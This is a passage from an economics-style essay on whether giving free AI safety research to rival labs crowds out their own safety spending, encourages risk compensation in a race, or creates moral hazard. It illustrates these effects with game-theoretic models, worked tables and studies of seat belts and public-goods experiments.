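In these results, a cautious lab is one that believes safety is expensive to achieve. The finding in favor of a much more cautious lab holds only if no lab but the winner can cause a disaster. If caution instead means expecting a disaster to do more harm, it is often better to help the less cautious lab. The case for a very large discount also assumes that the prize stays the same size however good the technology is. Jensen and colleagues solved the model by computer for many combinations of numbers, so their findings are patterns across those cases, not theorems. They had no data on how real labs respond.

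Their discount also isn't a gift of safety work, since a lab can spend cheaper computing power on performance. A free safety tool would enter the equations as a higher A. They did not study that change, but the version in which any lab can cause a disaster gives some idea of its effect. Let P be a rival's chance of not causing a disaster. At a given level of safety spending, the benefit of spending a little more is proportional to

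P × (1 − P) × the other labs' chances.

If a rival's P is 0.8, a free tool that doubles A raises its odds from 4 to 8 and its P to 0.89. P × (1 − P) falls from 0.16 to about 0.10, so the rival has less reason to spend. If the rival's P starts at 0.2, the same tool raises P to 0.33 and P × (1 − P) from 0.16 to 0.22, so the rival has more reason to spend.

If two rivals both get the tool, each also gains when the other becomes safer. Starting from 0.8, the benefit of further spending still falls by about 31 percent. For a small gift, the two effects balance when each rival's chance is two thirds, and at that point a disaster is already more likely than not. This calculation leaves out any change in labs' spending on performance, but it suggests that shared danger leads rivals to add to a free safety tool only if they think disaster is very likely. Otherwise, it suggests, the tool mostly replaces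 their own work.

### The staff it takes to use free research

Free research can also raise a rival's spending because the rival needs skilled people to use it. A lab can't do much with a paper on detecting deception unless it has researchers who understand the method and can adapt it to the lab's own models. A firm's *absorptive capacity* is the in-house skill it needs to use knowledge from elsewhere. Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, pointed out that firms do research partly to acquire this skill. They showed that leaks between competitors can lead an industry to do more research, not less as traditionally thought, because each firm has more to learn from the others.

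How much more worthwhile the gift makes a rival's own safety work depends on how hard the gift is to use. *Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) studied 1,719 business units of American manufacturers in the 1970s. Companies spent a larger share of sales on research in industries where managers rated basic sciences as more relevant to their work, and a slightly smaller share where they rated applied sciences as more relevant. The paper's explanation is that basic science isn't tailored to a company's needs, so the company must do more of its own research to use it. Research spending was also higher where useful knowledge came from universities than where it came from equipment suppliers. A paper on how deception arises in models is like the knowledge from universities, while a testing program that runs with one command is more like the knowledge from suppliers.

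Another possible explanation for the evidence, according to *R&D/Returns Causality*, is that some firms are better at research, so they spend more on it and get more out of it. Once the study accounts for such differences between firms, absorptive capacity no longer has a statistically significant effect.

Leahy and Neary (2007), in *Absorptive capacity, R&D spillovers, and public policy*, show that a firm's own research has no extra value as a way of learning from others if their knowledge is effortless to use, or if it is impossible to use. The extra value comes in between. One formula they discuss makes the amount of outside work a firm can use equal to

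(1 − δ) · x^δ · X^(1−δ),

where x is the firm's own research, X is the outside research and δ is the difficulty of using it, from 0 to 1. At a δ of 0.5, this is half the square root of x times X, so a firm with no research of its own can use none of anyone else's.

Putting this formula into the substitution model shows how difficulty changes the effect of a gift of 10. The careful rival still puts a weight of 0.2 on safety, and the laggard 0.02.

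| | No gift | Gift of 10, effortless to use | Gift of 10, δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful rival's own spending | 20 | 12 | 17.8 |
| Careful rival's total usable safety work | 20 | 22 | 24.4 |
| Laggard's own spending | 2 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Laggard's total usable safety work | 2 | 10 | 3.3 |

Compared with a gift that is effortless to use, the careful rival cuts its spending by only 2.2 instead of 8, because it needs its own researchers to make the gift useful. It ends up with more safety work as a result. The laggard also cuts its spending by less, but it can use only about a fifth of the gift, so its total safety work is 3.3 instead of 10. A low crowd-out rate may therefore be a bad sign for a provider that mainly wants to help laggards, since it can mean that they get little from the gift.

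Absorptive capacity reduces crowding out in this example but doesn't reverse it. Crowding in is more likely if a lab can't use the gift at all without hiring, say, two specialists, and the gift is valuable enough to justify the expense. But a laggard may not recognize that value. Cohen and Levinthal describe a "lockout", in which a firm that has stopped investing in a fast-moving field can't tell which new findings matter, so it sees no reason to start again. The longer it waits, the more it must spend to catch up. A laggard without safety researchers could ignore free research for years, even though it would have used a finished tool.

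### When only careful labs use the gift

Free safety research could make things worse even if no lab cuts its own safety spending (a crowd-out rate of zero). According to a 2026 argument for putting more effort into regulation, safety research mostly shows labs what further precautions they ought to take. Without regulation, careful labs slow down to take those precautions, while reckless labs ignore them. A lab that gets ahead can attract more investment and use its better models to speed up its own research, so its lead grows. The most advanced lab is then more likely to be a reckless one.

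Labs don't take every precaution they know about. *Best practices already exist*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, argues that AI companies leave many cheap safety measures unused. It cites the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who describes a list of 40 measures that would help a great deal and don't seem hard, but that companies have no interest in taking. The essay also notes that even Anthropic scored only 35 percent in the 2024 risk-management ratings by SaferAI, an organization that assesses AI companies. But this also counts against part of the argument. If the careful labs don't adopt new precautions either, the research doesn't slow them down, and it fails because nobody uses it.

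Reckless labs have a commercial reason to adopt safety methods that also make their products more reliable, and labs do copy parts of one another's safety frameworks. The argument is more convincing for precautions that protect only the public, such as delaying a release to investigate a warning sign.

Labs also face some outside rules. In September 2026, five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) and the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, the accord requires four layers of safety controls and audits. If the audits work, they could make it harder for a signatory to ignore a precaution that the others have adopted. But the accord has no penalties, doesn't limit how fast labs develop AI, and doesn't bind a laggard that hasn't signed it.

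How far a careful lab falls behind depends on how much computing power and time its precautions take. Gan's model covers the period between an AI system that can automate the programming of other AI systems and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. A lab at full speed puts half of its computing power into capability research and 5 percent into safety, and gets through this period in 18 months. If it raises the safety share to 10 percent by taking computing power from capability research, Gan's formula gives 18.6 months. A delay of less than three weeks could matter in a close race, but it isn't obviously enough to make a careful lab irrelevant. However, this estimate counts only the computing power moved to safety. If a model fails a safety test, the lab may also have to spend months finding the cause and retraining the model.

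Some free safety work also speeds up careful labs. Suppose a careful lab tests each model for six weeks before release and a reckless lab tests for one. A free tool that cuts the six weeks of tests to three saves the careful lab three weeks and the reckless lab at most one, so the careful lab gains at least two weeks on its rival with every release. By contrast, a new finding that calls for four more weeks of tests puts the careful lab further behind if the reckless lab ignores it.

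## Risk compensation: cheaper safety is spent on speed

If a free tool saves a lab three weeks of safety testing, the lab can use that time to run more tests or release its model three weeks sooner. Releasing sooner trades part of the tool's safety benefit for speed. This is *risk compensation*, taking more risk because an activity has become safer. The lab may still spend as much on safety as before, so some of the risk can return even when the crowd-out rate is zero.

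### Seat belts and racing drivers

The best-known example is car safety. In 1966 the United States introduced rules requiring seat belts and other safety devices in vehicles. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would be 20 percent higher without the devices. But the economist Sam Peltzman found in *Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) that the rules had not reduced deaths at all. He argued that drivers who felt safer drove less carefully. Fewer people died inside cars, but more pedestrians died and there were more non-fatal accidents.

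Later studies found a much smaller effect. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found that drivers took some extra risks, but that the protection from the devices far outweighed those risks. Seat-belt laws allow a better test, because American states passed them in different years. If belted drivers took more risks, more pedestrians and cyclists should have died after a state passed its law. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) found no significant sign of riskier driving.

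*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) repeated the analysis with data up to 2019. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt cut deaths among people in vehicles by 5 to 9 percent, with no clear change in deaths among people outside them. A few versions of the calculation showed a rise in deaths outside vehicles, including most of those that gave more weight to populous states, so a small amount of risk compensation is still possible. In the interview *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman called the 1975 study "a primitive piece of work" and said that critics dispute how big the response is, not whether it exists.

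A small gain in speed is worth much more to racing drivers, who are trying to beat other cars, than to most drivers. *Notes on risk compensation*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites research on NASCAR racing as especially strong evidence of a large risk compensation effect. AI labs are more like racing drivers than commuters, so the seat-belt results are only mildly reassuring about what labs would do with a free safety tool.

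### One lab with no rivals

A lab might use up a safety gain even without competitors. *Notes on risk compensation* shows this with a model that leaves out competition and crowding out. People outside the lab do all the safety work, in an amount S. The lab then chooses C, which represents how capable its AI system is and how widely the lab uses it. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is e^(−C/S), which increases with S and decreases with C.

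The lab values a catastrophe at 0 and a good outcome at C + k. Here k measures how much better the lab thinks life without the system is than a catastrophe. It therefore chooses C to make this as large as possible:

e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

The lab's best choice is C = S − k, or zero if S is less than k. Each extra unit of safety work leads the lab to add one unit of capability. The table shows what happens when outsiders double their safety work from 10 to 20.

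| | Capability before | Risk before | Risk after, same capability | New capability | Risk after, new capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0 | 10 | 63% | 39% | 20 | 63% |
| k = 5 | 5 | 39% | 22% | 15 | 53% |

When k is 0, the lab uses the whole safety gain to go faster, so the risk of catastrophe doesn't fall. When k is 5, the free safety work raises the risk. The lab starts out fairly cautious because it would rather have no system than a catastrophe. But once the system can be worth 15 to it, the 5 it would have without the system matters less, and it accepts more risk. The lab's expected payoff rises from about 6.1 to 9.4, but everyone else who would suffer from the catastrophe faces a higher risk and may gain much less from the system.

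The essay compares safety work to a price cut. Adding capability adds risk, and when it adds less risk than before, the lab adds more capability, as a buyer buys more when a price falls. The comparison holds only if the safety work makes *further* capability less dangerous. If a free tool removes a danger that is the same however capable the system is, adding capability is as risky as before, and the lab's choice doesn't change.

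For a safety gain to make a lab speed up, the lab must also have been holding back over safety concerns. One reader of the essay objected that AI developers show no such restraint at present and perhaps never will. If labs are already going as fast as they can, a safety gain can't make them go faster, so it is all benefit. The essay replies that safety concerns do little to limit today's systems, but that this could change once systems promise enormous benefits and carry large risks. As a possible early case, it suggests that training models on human feedback, which made them more reliable, may have made some labs comfortable releasing more capable ones.

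AI labs may be becoming more willing to slow down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of capabilities so that safety research could catch up, and that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. If labs slow down because of the danger, free safety work will give them a reason to speed up again. Risk compensation could then be strongest among labs that have started to behave responsibly.

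### The safety-performance tradeoff

Competition gives a lab another reason to use safety improvements to move faster. Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe described this in their 2022 safety-performance tradeoff model. Modeling Cooperation, which worked with Trager on an interactive version, introduces the model with a puzzle in which researchers find a cheap way to make many AI systems act according to human values. They tell every relevant company and government about it, but a few years later companies release systems that are just as risky as before.

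The model starts with a curve showing the best performance a lab can get at each level of safety. A lab that accepts more risk can build a more capable system. A safety breakthrough shifts the curve, making a system with the same performance safer. Each lab can then try to get ahead of its rivals at less risk than before, so they all move along the new curve towards higher performance, giving up at least some of the safety they would have gained by leaving performance unchanged.

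A small example shows how the whole gain can disappear. Two labs compete for a prize, and each lab's chance of winning is its share of their combined performance. If the winner's performance is p, its system causes a disaster with probability p/A, and then nobody gets the prize. A measures how good the available safety methods are. The first lab chooses its performance, p₁, to make this as large as possible:

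p₁ / (p₁ + p₂) × (1 − p₁/A)

The second lab does the same with p₂. Neither lab gains by changing its choice when both choose a performance of A/3, which makes the chance of disaster one third whatever A is. With an A of 90, each lab chooses 30. If a free safety method raises A to 120 and both labs stay at 30, the risk falls to 25 percent. But each lab would then gain by going a little faster than the other. They stop at 40, where the risk is 33 percent again and neither is more likely to win than before.

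### The performance boundary

At any given time, a lab has limited computing power and a limited number of good ideas, so beyond some point raising performance further takes too many resources. In the tradeoff model, this limit is the *performance boundary*. A lab that has reached it can't use a safety gain to raise performance, so the gain makes its system safer.

Suppose the boundary in the two-lab example is 40. The table compares two careful labs with two careless ones, which act as if a disaster were only half as likely as it is. The careless labs would choose a performance of 60 when A is 90, but they can't exceed 40.

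| Quality of safety methods (A) | Careful labs' performance | Risk | Careless labs' performance | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 30 | 33% | 40 | 44% |
| 120 | 40 | 33% | 40 | 33% |
| 180 | 40 | 22% | 40 | 22% |
| 240 | 40 | 17% | 40 | 17% |

Raising A from 90 to 120 doesn't reduce the careful labs' risk, because they use the whole improvement to go faster, but it cuts the careless labs' risk from 44 to 33 percent. The tradeoff model surprisingly implies that small safety gains may help most at the labs that care least about safety. According to Modeling Cooperation, if labs already hold back for safety's sake, only the largest improvements are sure to make the outcome safer.

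The result resembles the corner in the substitution model, except that here the laggard has no more speed to gain, rather than no safety spending left to cut. Both results require the laggard to use the free safety work, which it may not do if it lacks the staff or the interest.

A safety gain that depends on the boundary may not last. Modeling Cooperation notes that a safety improvement could itself help researchers find technology that pushes the boundary out. More computing power would also push it out. If the boundary in the example moves from 40 to 60 while A stays at 180, both pairs of labs speed up to 60 and the risk returns to 33 percent. So safety methods would have to keep improving to hold the risk at 22 percent.

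The tradeoff model can also produce backfire, but only if the safety improvement works at every level of performance and a particular formula decides who wins the race. Modeling Cooperation considers this very unlikely in practice. Backfire in the one-lab model also depends on a convenient formula, in which safety work is equally useful at any capability and the lab's appetite for capability has no limit. In related models too, the result depends on how safety and performance improve. Jensen and colleagues found that cheaper computing power can make competing labs safer or less safe, depending on whether it helps safety or performance more. Free safety work therefore seems more likely to lose part of its benefit than to increase total risk.

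### How much of the gain a race might use up

Gan quantifies a partial loss in a model of three racing labs. Finishing a year ahead of a rival multiplies a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize over that rival by 2.5. In the main scenario, each lab puts 50 percent of its computing power into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent.

If safety research becomes 1.25 times as productive and the labs don't change speed, the risk falls from 75 to 63 percent. But the labs raise their research share to 61 percent, so the risk falls only to 66 percent and they lose about a quarter of the gain. By Gan's formula for the length of the race, the extra research saves them only about five weeks out of 18 months.

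| Productivity of safety research | Risk at unchanged speed | Research share after labs respond | Risk after labs respond | Share of gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (main scenario) | 75% | 50% | 75% | – |
| 1.25 | 63% | 61% | 66% | 26% |
| 1.5 | 51% | 78% | 59% | 34% |
| 2 | 32% | 95% | 44% | 29% |

The labs speed up because waiting becomes slightly less worthwhile. Each month of delay gives safety research time to make later systems less dangerous. When the research is more productive, a month removes a larger fraction of the danger ahead, but less danger is left to remove. At the speeds in the main scenario, these effects nearly cancel out, and a 10 percent rise in productivity makes a month of delay worth about 2 percent less. Each lab was already weighing that month against a better chance at the prize, so this small drop is enough to make it go faster.

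Once productivity reaches twice its original level, the labs can't speed up any further, because they already put 95 percent of their computing power into research and the other 5 percent into safety. That leaves none to serve customers, but Gan's model leaves out the revenue they would lose. Real labs need that revenue, so they would probably speed up less than they do in the model.

A different omission makes the figures too optimistic. Every lab in the model must put 5 percent of its computing power into safety, so the model can show changes in speed but not crowding out. Gan assumes that half of a lab's safety learning needs no computing power of its own, and that the other half grows with the square root of the safety share. With research 1.25 times as productive, a lab free to cut its safety share could lower it from 5 percent to 1.8 percent and still learn as fast as before. If all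 three labs did that, the free safety work would leave the risk unchanged at 75 percent. A rival that both cut its safety share and sped up would lose more of the gain than one that did only one or the other.

The inputs are illustrative. The 75 percent comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and every row of the table depends on it. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10 percent. If the risk at full speed is below about 12 percent, the model can't reproduce labs that put half their computing power into research, because labs facing so little risk would go even faster. So the loss of 26 to 34 percent is an example of how large risk compensation could be, and is little help in predicting what labs would do if the danger were much smaller.

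A gift that makes safety research more productive can also lead labs to slow down, if it makes that research worth waiting for. When safety research is only three quarters as productive as in the main scenario, the labs put 95 percent of their computing power into capability research, and the risk is 89 percent. They gain little by waiting, because safety research would achieve so little in the meantime. Raising productivity to the main scenario's level would cut the risk to 81 percent if the labs kept going at the same speed. But they reduce capability research's share to 50 percent, and the risk falls to 75 percent.

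### When faster safety progress supports restraint

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* finds a similar effect for a different reason. In its model, the safety threshold advances at a speed g between 0 and 1, and the two firms have a top speed of 1. They can race at top speed or follow the threshold together without risk. Faster safety progress makes it easier for them to keep to the safe pace.

In the simplest version, the rate of disaster is the same number, λ, however far the leading firm has gone past the threshold. Let α be the rate at which a firm's profit grows as its own AI improves, and β the rate at which its profit falls as its rival's AI improves. The firms can hold back together if

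λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β),

and they can end up racing forever if

λ ≤ (1 − g)α.

Racing makes a firm faster by 1 − g, so a higher g means less extra speed for the same danger. The table uses α = 2, β = 1 and λ = 0.4.

| Speed of safety progress (g) | Lowest λ at which firms can hold back | Highest λ at which firms can race forever | Possible outcomes when λ is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Racing |
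| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Racing or restraint |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Restraint |

Even the firms that hold back use safety progress to go faster. When g rises from 0.7 to 0.9, their speed rises by the same amount, but they never pass the threshold, so the extra speed adds no risk. Going faster in response to safety progress is harmful only if the added speed more than offsets the safety gained.

A gift that makes *dangerous* systems less dangerous has the opposite effect in this model. With a g of 0.7 and a λ of 0.4, the firms might be holding back together. If a free tool halves λ to 0.2, it falls below the 0.3 needed for restraint, so the firms race and face a risk they didn't face before. This is risk compensation, because the danger had kept them from racing.

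Much of the disagreement with Gan therefore comes from what the safety work does. In Gan's model, more productive safety research lowers the danger at every level of capability, and no level above the starting point is completely safe. That is closer to halving λ than to raising g. Timing also matters, because Gan's labs each choose a research share once and keep it, so they can't respond later to whether their rivals slow down. The two firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* watch each other and can change speed at any moment. If one races, the other can race too, so holding back can be in even a selfish firm's interest.

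Real labs are somewhere between the two, because they react to one another but often keep their best models private for a while. When the paper adds a delay before a firm can see its rival's progress, restraint becomes harder to sustain, because a firm can build a lead before its rival notices. At intermediate levels of danger, the firms can hold back together only if the delay is short enough.

Free safety work could also have only a limited effect on g. One free tool moves the threshold forward once, and providers would have to keep publishing to make it advance faster year after year. Even then, at a g of 0.7, the firms may still race if each expects the other to. If the danger grows with the distance past the threshold, racing can remain possible even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

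### A gift of safety work is also a gift of resources

When a rival downloads a safety tool that it would otherwise have built, it frees engineers for other work. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how firms divide extra resources between speed and safety. The firms are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work as well as people can. In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it doesn't always make AGI more dangerous.

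Extra resources can raise or lower the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe once somebody builds it, depending on whether the market is above or below a critical size. Below that size, firms expect to benefit from reaching AGI, while above it they race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off.

In this model, a provider that saves its rivals money will speed them up, but may or may not make them less safe. Splitting a fixed amount of resources among more firms puts more of the total into speed and raises the chance of catastrophe. A free tool acts partly like extra resources, but it also makes the systems that use it safer. That direct benefit could outweigh the harm even where extra money alone would raise the risk.

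### Falling behind in an experimental race

These models assume that firms calculate their best response. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a race instead. They recruited participants online and put them in pairs, with each person playing a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose safe or unsafe development. A safe choice moved the player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more that round.

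The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 points, or the two players split the points if they tied. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which that player had chosen unsafe development, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The analysis covered 338 participants in 172 pairs.

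Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but they found no significant difference. They had also predicted that people who disliked risk in a separate task would choose safe development more often, and the data did not support that either.

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns. The clearest was that people copied their opponents. Among players who were level and had just played safe, the odds of choosing unsafe development were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it. There was weaker evidence that being behind mattered too. When both players had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about a third higher for each step a player was behind, but this was statistically significant only when the analysis also accounted for the player's first-round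 choice. Among players who had just chosen unsafe development against a safe opponent, the estimated odds were instead lower for those further behind. These patterns don't establish that falling behind causes people to take risks, because the researchers found them after their original predictions had failed and because each choice depends on everything that happened earlier in the race.

If labs behave like these players, a rival that is behind may be more likely than the leader to use free safety work to speed up. A rival may also speed up because it sees others do so after receiving the work, even if it would have been happy to keep the extra safety. The copying pattern makes the second possibility more plausible, although it comes from people playing a short game for small stakes.

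No participant in the experiment received safety work from a competitor. The closest comparison is between the groups with different maximum risks, since a game with a 60 percent maximum is a safer version of the game with a 90 percent maximum. Risk compensation would lead people to choose unsafe development more often in the safer game, but they didn't do so significantly more often. However, nobody saw their game become safer partway through, as a lab would when a rival published a new tool. The setbacks also hurt only the player who suffered them, whereas an AI catastrophe could hurt every lab and everyone else. Because every participant had a competitor, the experiment can't show how much of the risk-taking was due to competition.

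## Moral hazard: the rival neglects safety because it expects to be covered

A lab can also cut its safety spending because it expects free safety work that it hasn't yet received. Suppose a laggard sets next year's budget in December and plans to build no testing tools, because a more careful competitor has published new ones every summer. If the competitor publishes none next summer, the laggard will have neither the tools nor the time to build them. This differs from the substitution model, in which a rival responds to work it already has. Because the cut comes before the release, comparing budgets just before and after the release would miss it.

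This is *moral hazard*, which means taking less care because someone else will bear part of the consequences. Parents who expect their children to support them in old age may save too little for the same reason.

### The Samaritan's dilemma

The best-known version of the problem comes from the economist James Buchanan's 1975 essay *The Samaritan's Dilemma*. A Samaritan wants to help someone in need but also wants that person to work, and the person has less reason to work if help is coming. According to an article on the economics site ProMarket, economists usually cite the essay to show how help harms the people who receive it, but Buchanan also worried about lasting harm to the helper.

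Suppose a provider and a laggard each have 100 at stake, and both lose it if the laggard's next system causes a disaster. The chance of disaster is 40 percent if neither works on the system's safety, 15 percent if only the laggard does, 8 percent if only the provider does, and 5 percent if both do. Helping costs the provider 2, and the laggard's own safety work costs it 5. The table shows what each can expect to end up with, the provider first.

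| | Laggard does its own safety work | Laggard does none |
|---|---|---|
| Provider helps | 93, 90 | 90, 92 |
| Provider doesn't help | 85, 80 | 60, 60 |

The provider does better by helping, whether or not the laggard works on safety. It gets 93 instead of 85 if the laggard does the work, and 90 instead of 60 if it doesn't. The laggard can predict this. With help, its own work would cut the risk only from 8 to 5 percent. That would raise its payoff by 3, but doing the work would lower it by 5, so it does none. Without a provider, it would have done the work to get 80 instead of 60. Both labs rank the four outcomes in the same order as the players in Buchanan's game, as Sescon describes it in *The conditional altruist and the Samaritan's dilemma*.

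The laggard has exploited the provider, but the help still makes everyone safer, because the risk is 8 percent instead of 15 percent with no provider. Marciano (2022), in *Sado-masochism in Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma*, argues that at some levels of altruism there is no dilemma. Both players are satisfied, and neither could do better without making the other worse off. The second condition also holds between the two labs, but the public, which has no say in what they do, would prefer a risk of 5 percent.

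### Why the provider can't credibly threaten to withhold help

The provider could announce that it will help only if the laggard does its own safety work. If the laggard believed this, it would expect to get 90 by doing the work and 60 by not doing it, so it would do the work. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) describes how this kind of conditional commitment solves the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. If one player can bind itself to cooperate only when the other does, the other has a reason to cooperate.

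But suppose the laggard ignores the announcement and does nothing. The provider is left with 90 if it helps anyway, but only 60 if it carries out its threat, because it would suffer the same disaster as the laggard. The laggard knows this, so the threat doesn't change what it does.

Making help more expensive doesn't solve the problem. Help is worth 32 to the provider if the laggard has done nothing, since it cuts the risk from 40 to 8 percent. It is worth only 10 if the laggard has done its own work. So the provider helps in both cases if helping costs less than 10, and in neither if it costs more than 32. In between, it helps only if the laggard has done nothing, even though it threatened to help only if the laggard did its own work.

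Competition could put the provider in that middle range. Suppose the safety tool also improves the laggard's product, which costs the provider 15 in lost sales and brings the total cost of helping to 17. If the laggard does its own safety work, the provider keeps the tool and the laggard gets 80. If the laggard does nothing, the provider shares the tool and the laggard gets 92. The laggard could therefore gain by closing its safety team before the provider decides. This corresponds to Buchanan's passive dilemma, in which, as Sescon explains, the recipient acts in a way that leads the other party to help.

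Buchanan called the willingness to refuse help "strategic courage". *Altruism and Strategic Courage. Inside Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma* finds that more altruistic Samaritans are less likely to show it. A lab that wants to protect itself is in much the same position, because the more it fears a disaster, the more it loses by refusing to help. The labs most worried about AI are therefore probably the least able to convince rivals that they would refuse.

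### Committing first to do little

A laggard that closes its safety team early moves first, before the provider decides how much to spend. Varian's result on sequential contributions implies that this can leave the provider to pay for all the safety work and can lower total spending. In the earlier example of two labs that cared equally about safety, the total fell from 22.2 to 20. Moving first doesn't benefit a laggard that would have spent nothing anyway.

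The total can fall much further if the lab that cares more about safety moves first and holds back. *Sequential versus simultaneous contributions to public goods* (Gächter, Nosenzo and colleagues, 2009) tested this with 192 students. In each round, two players each divided 17 tokens between a private account and a shared one that benefited both. The player who gained more from the shared account would have contributed 15 tokens if the other contributed none, while the player who gained less would have contributed only 6. In theory, the high-value player contributes all 15 when both choose at once. If the high-value player moves first, they do better to contribute nothing and let the other contribute 6, because they then earn 1,340 points instead of 1,150.

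The students contributed an average of 14.3 tokens per pair when they chose at the same time, and 10.2 when the high-value player went first. The drop is smaller than the theory predicts but statistically significant.

The closest case to moral hazard is the one in which the low-value player goes first. That player should pay nothing and leave the other to pay 15, but only 4 percent of games ended that way. In 49 percent of games, the high-value player contributed less than was in its own interest, in effect punishing its partner at its own expense. This punishment became more common as players gained experience. People therefore sometimes refuse to help even when refusing hurts them and their partner was chosen at random, so a laggard could be wrong to count on a provider's self-interest. But the students risked only some of their earnings, whereas a provider that refused to help would raise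 its own risk of disaster.

The students were much less willing to reward generosity. In another version, the low-value player gained even less from the shared account, so a high-value player who went first had nothing to gain by holding back. The high-value player was predicted to pay for everything and the other player nothing, and Gächter and colleagues found that the results were very close to this. This is a poor sign for a provider that gives first and hopes its rivals will do their share in return.

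Labs also choose when to act. *Endogenous Move Structure and Voluntary Provision of Public Goods* (Nosenzo and Sefton, 2010) reports an experiment in which players could choose when to contribute. They avoided the order in which a high-value player commits to a low contribution, and tended to wait instead. Commitment may therefore be less harmful than Varian's theory implies, although late safety work may be less useful if models are advancing quickly.

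### Giving before a negotiation

A gift can also affect what rivals will agree to later. *Global environmental problems* (Hoel, 1991), as summarized in *Unilateral actions* (Brandt, 2003), models two countries that each weigh the benefit of lower total emissions against the cost of their own cuts. If one unilaterally cuts more than its own interest requires, the other cuts less, so total emissions fall by less than the unilateral cut. Total emissions can even rise if the countries negotiate afterwards, because the unilateral cut leaves the other country better off without a deal, so it can hold out for a deal that requires smaller cuts from it.

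In a similar example, two labs each have 10 safety projects that the other can't do. Each project costs the lab that does it 3 and is worth 2 to each lab, so neither lab does any without an agreement. If they agree to do all 20, each lab spends 30 and gets benefits worth 40.

Suppose the first lab does 8 of its projects before the talks begin. The second lab already has a benefit of 16, and the full agreement would leave it with only 10, so it refuses. The first lab has two projects left to offer, which are worth a total of 4 to the second. Each of the second lab's own projects costs it 1 more than it gains, so it will agree to do at most 4 in return. The two labs therefore do at most 14 projects instead of 20, unless the first lab pays the second to do more.

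*Climate Policy Negotiations with Incomplete Information* (Konrad and Thum, 2014) found a related problem when countries don't know each other's costs. A country that commits in advance to large cuts leaves less to gain from cooperation, which makes an efficient agreement less likely. In the example, the labs' combined gain from doing all the remaining projects falls from 20 to 12.

This would apply to AI developers only if they expected to negotiate over safety, which is plausible now that five of them have signed the White House accord. The gift would also have to leave a rival better off if no agreement is reached, and it would have to be impossible to take back, as published research is. Finally, the provider would need to have little else to offer, which is doubtful. A promise to slow down may be what labs want most from one another, and a lab can still offer that after publishing its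 safety research.

Many safety goods are also more like cheaper equipment for cutting emissions than like a cut in emissions. If a free tool lowered the cost of each project from 3 to 1.5, both labs would do all 10 of their projects without an agreement, because each project is worth 2 to the lab that does it.

Brandt describes another way acting alone could help. Suppose countries are unsure how much it costs to cut emissions, but know that their costs are similar. A country that finds out the cost is low can show this by making large cuts, and the others then cut more too. Potters (2005) tests a similar prediction about charity, that donors who don't know how good a cause is will copy one who does. A lab that does a lot of safety work and still competes well might likewise persuade its rivals that the work is affordable. But Brandt warns that the country that acts alone is the one that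 expects the strongest response from the others, so it has probably overestimated that response.

### When a rival would count on help

A rival will neglect safety only if it is fairly sure that help will come. By doing nothing, the laggard in the first table gains 2 if the provider helps and loses 20 if the provider doesn't, so it should do nothing only if it is at least 91 percent sure of getting help. A provider's habit of publishing doesn't justify that much confidence. The laggard also has to expect the research to succeed, to solve the problem that its own model has, and to arrive before the model's release.

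A laggard with less to lose needs less confidence that help will come before it skips its own safety work. If it has only 40 at stake, 57 percent is enough. Suppose it correctly estimates a 60 percent chance of help and so does no work of its own. The chance of disaster is 8 percent if help comes and 40 percent if it doesn't, so the overall risk is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 40, or about 21 percent. With no provider to rely on, the laggard would have done its own work and the risk would have been 15 percent. The provider's help therefore backfires, even though the laggard has judged its own interests correctly.

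A laggard with less than 20 at stake wouldn't do the safety work even without a provider, so expecting help doesn't reduce its effort. A lab with more than about 167 at stake would do its own work even if it were certain of help. Moral hazard affects only labs in between, which would do the work if they expected no help but not if they expected someone else to do it.

The help must also cover the rival's own risk, much of which comes from its own models. A provider can publish a test for deception, but the rival's staff have to run it on their model, interpret the results, and retrain the model or delay its release if it fails. The provider usually can't even examine the model before release. In the example, help alone cuts the laggard's risk from 40 to 8 percent. If it cut the risk only to 30 percent, the laggard would do its own safety work, because it would get 90 by doing the work and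 70 by doing nothing. For a laggard with 100 at stake to do nothing, help alone must bring the risk below 10 percent, which papers and testing tools rarely seem likely to do.

Some help protects people without any effort from the rival. A lab that finds and fixes security flaws in widely used software makes it harder for hackers to do damage with a rival's model, even if the rival has no safeguards. A rival could reasonably count on such help, so it raises a more serious moral hazard concern than research papers do.

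### Repeated dealings and limits on help

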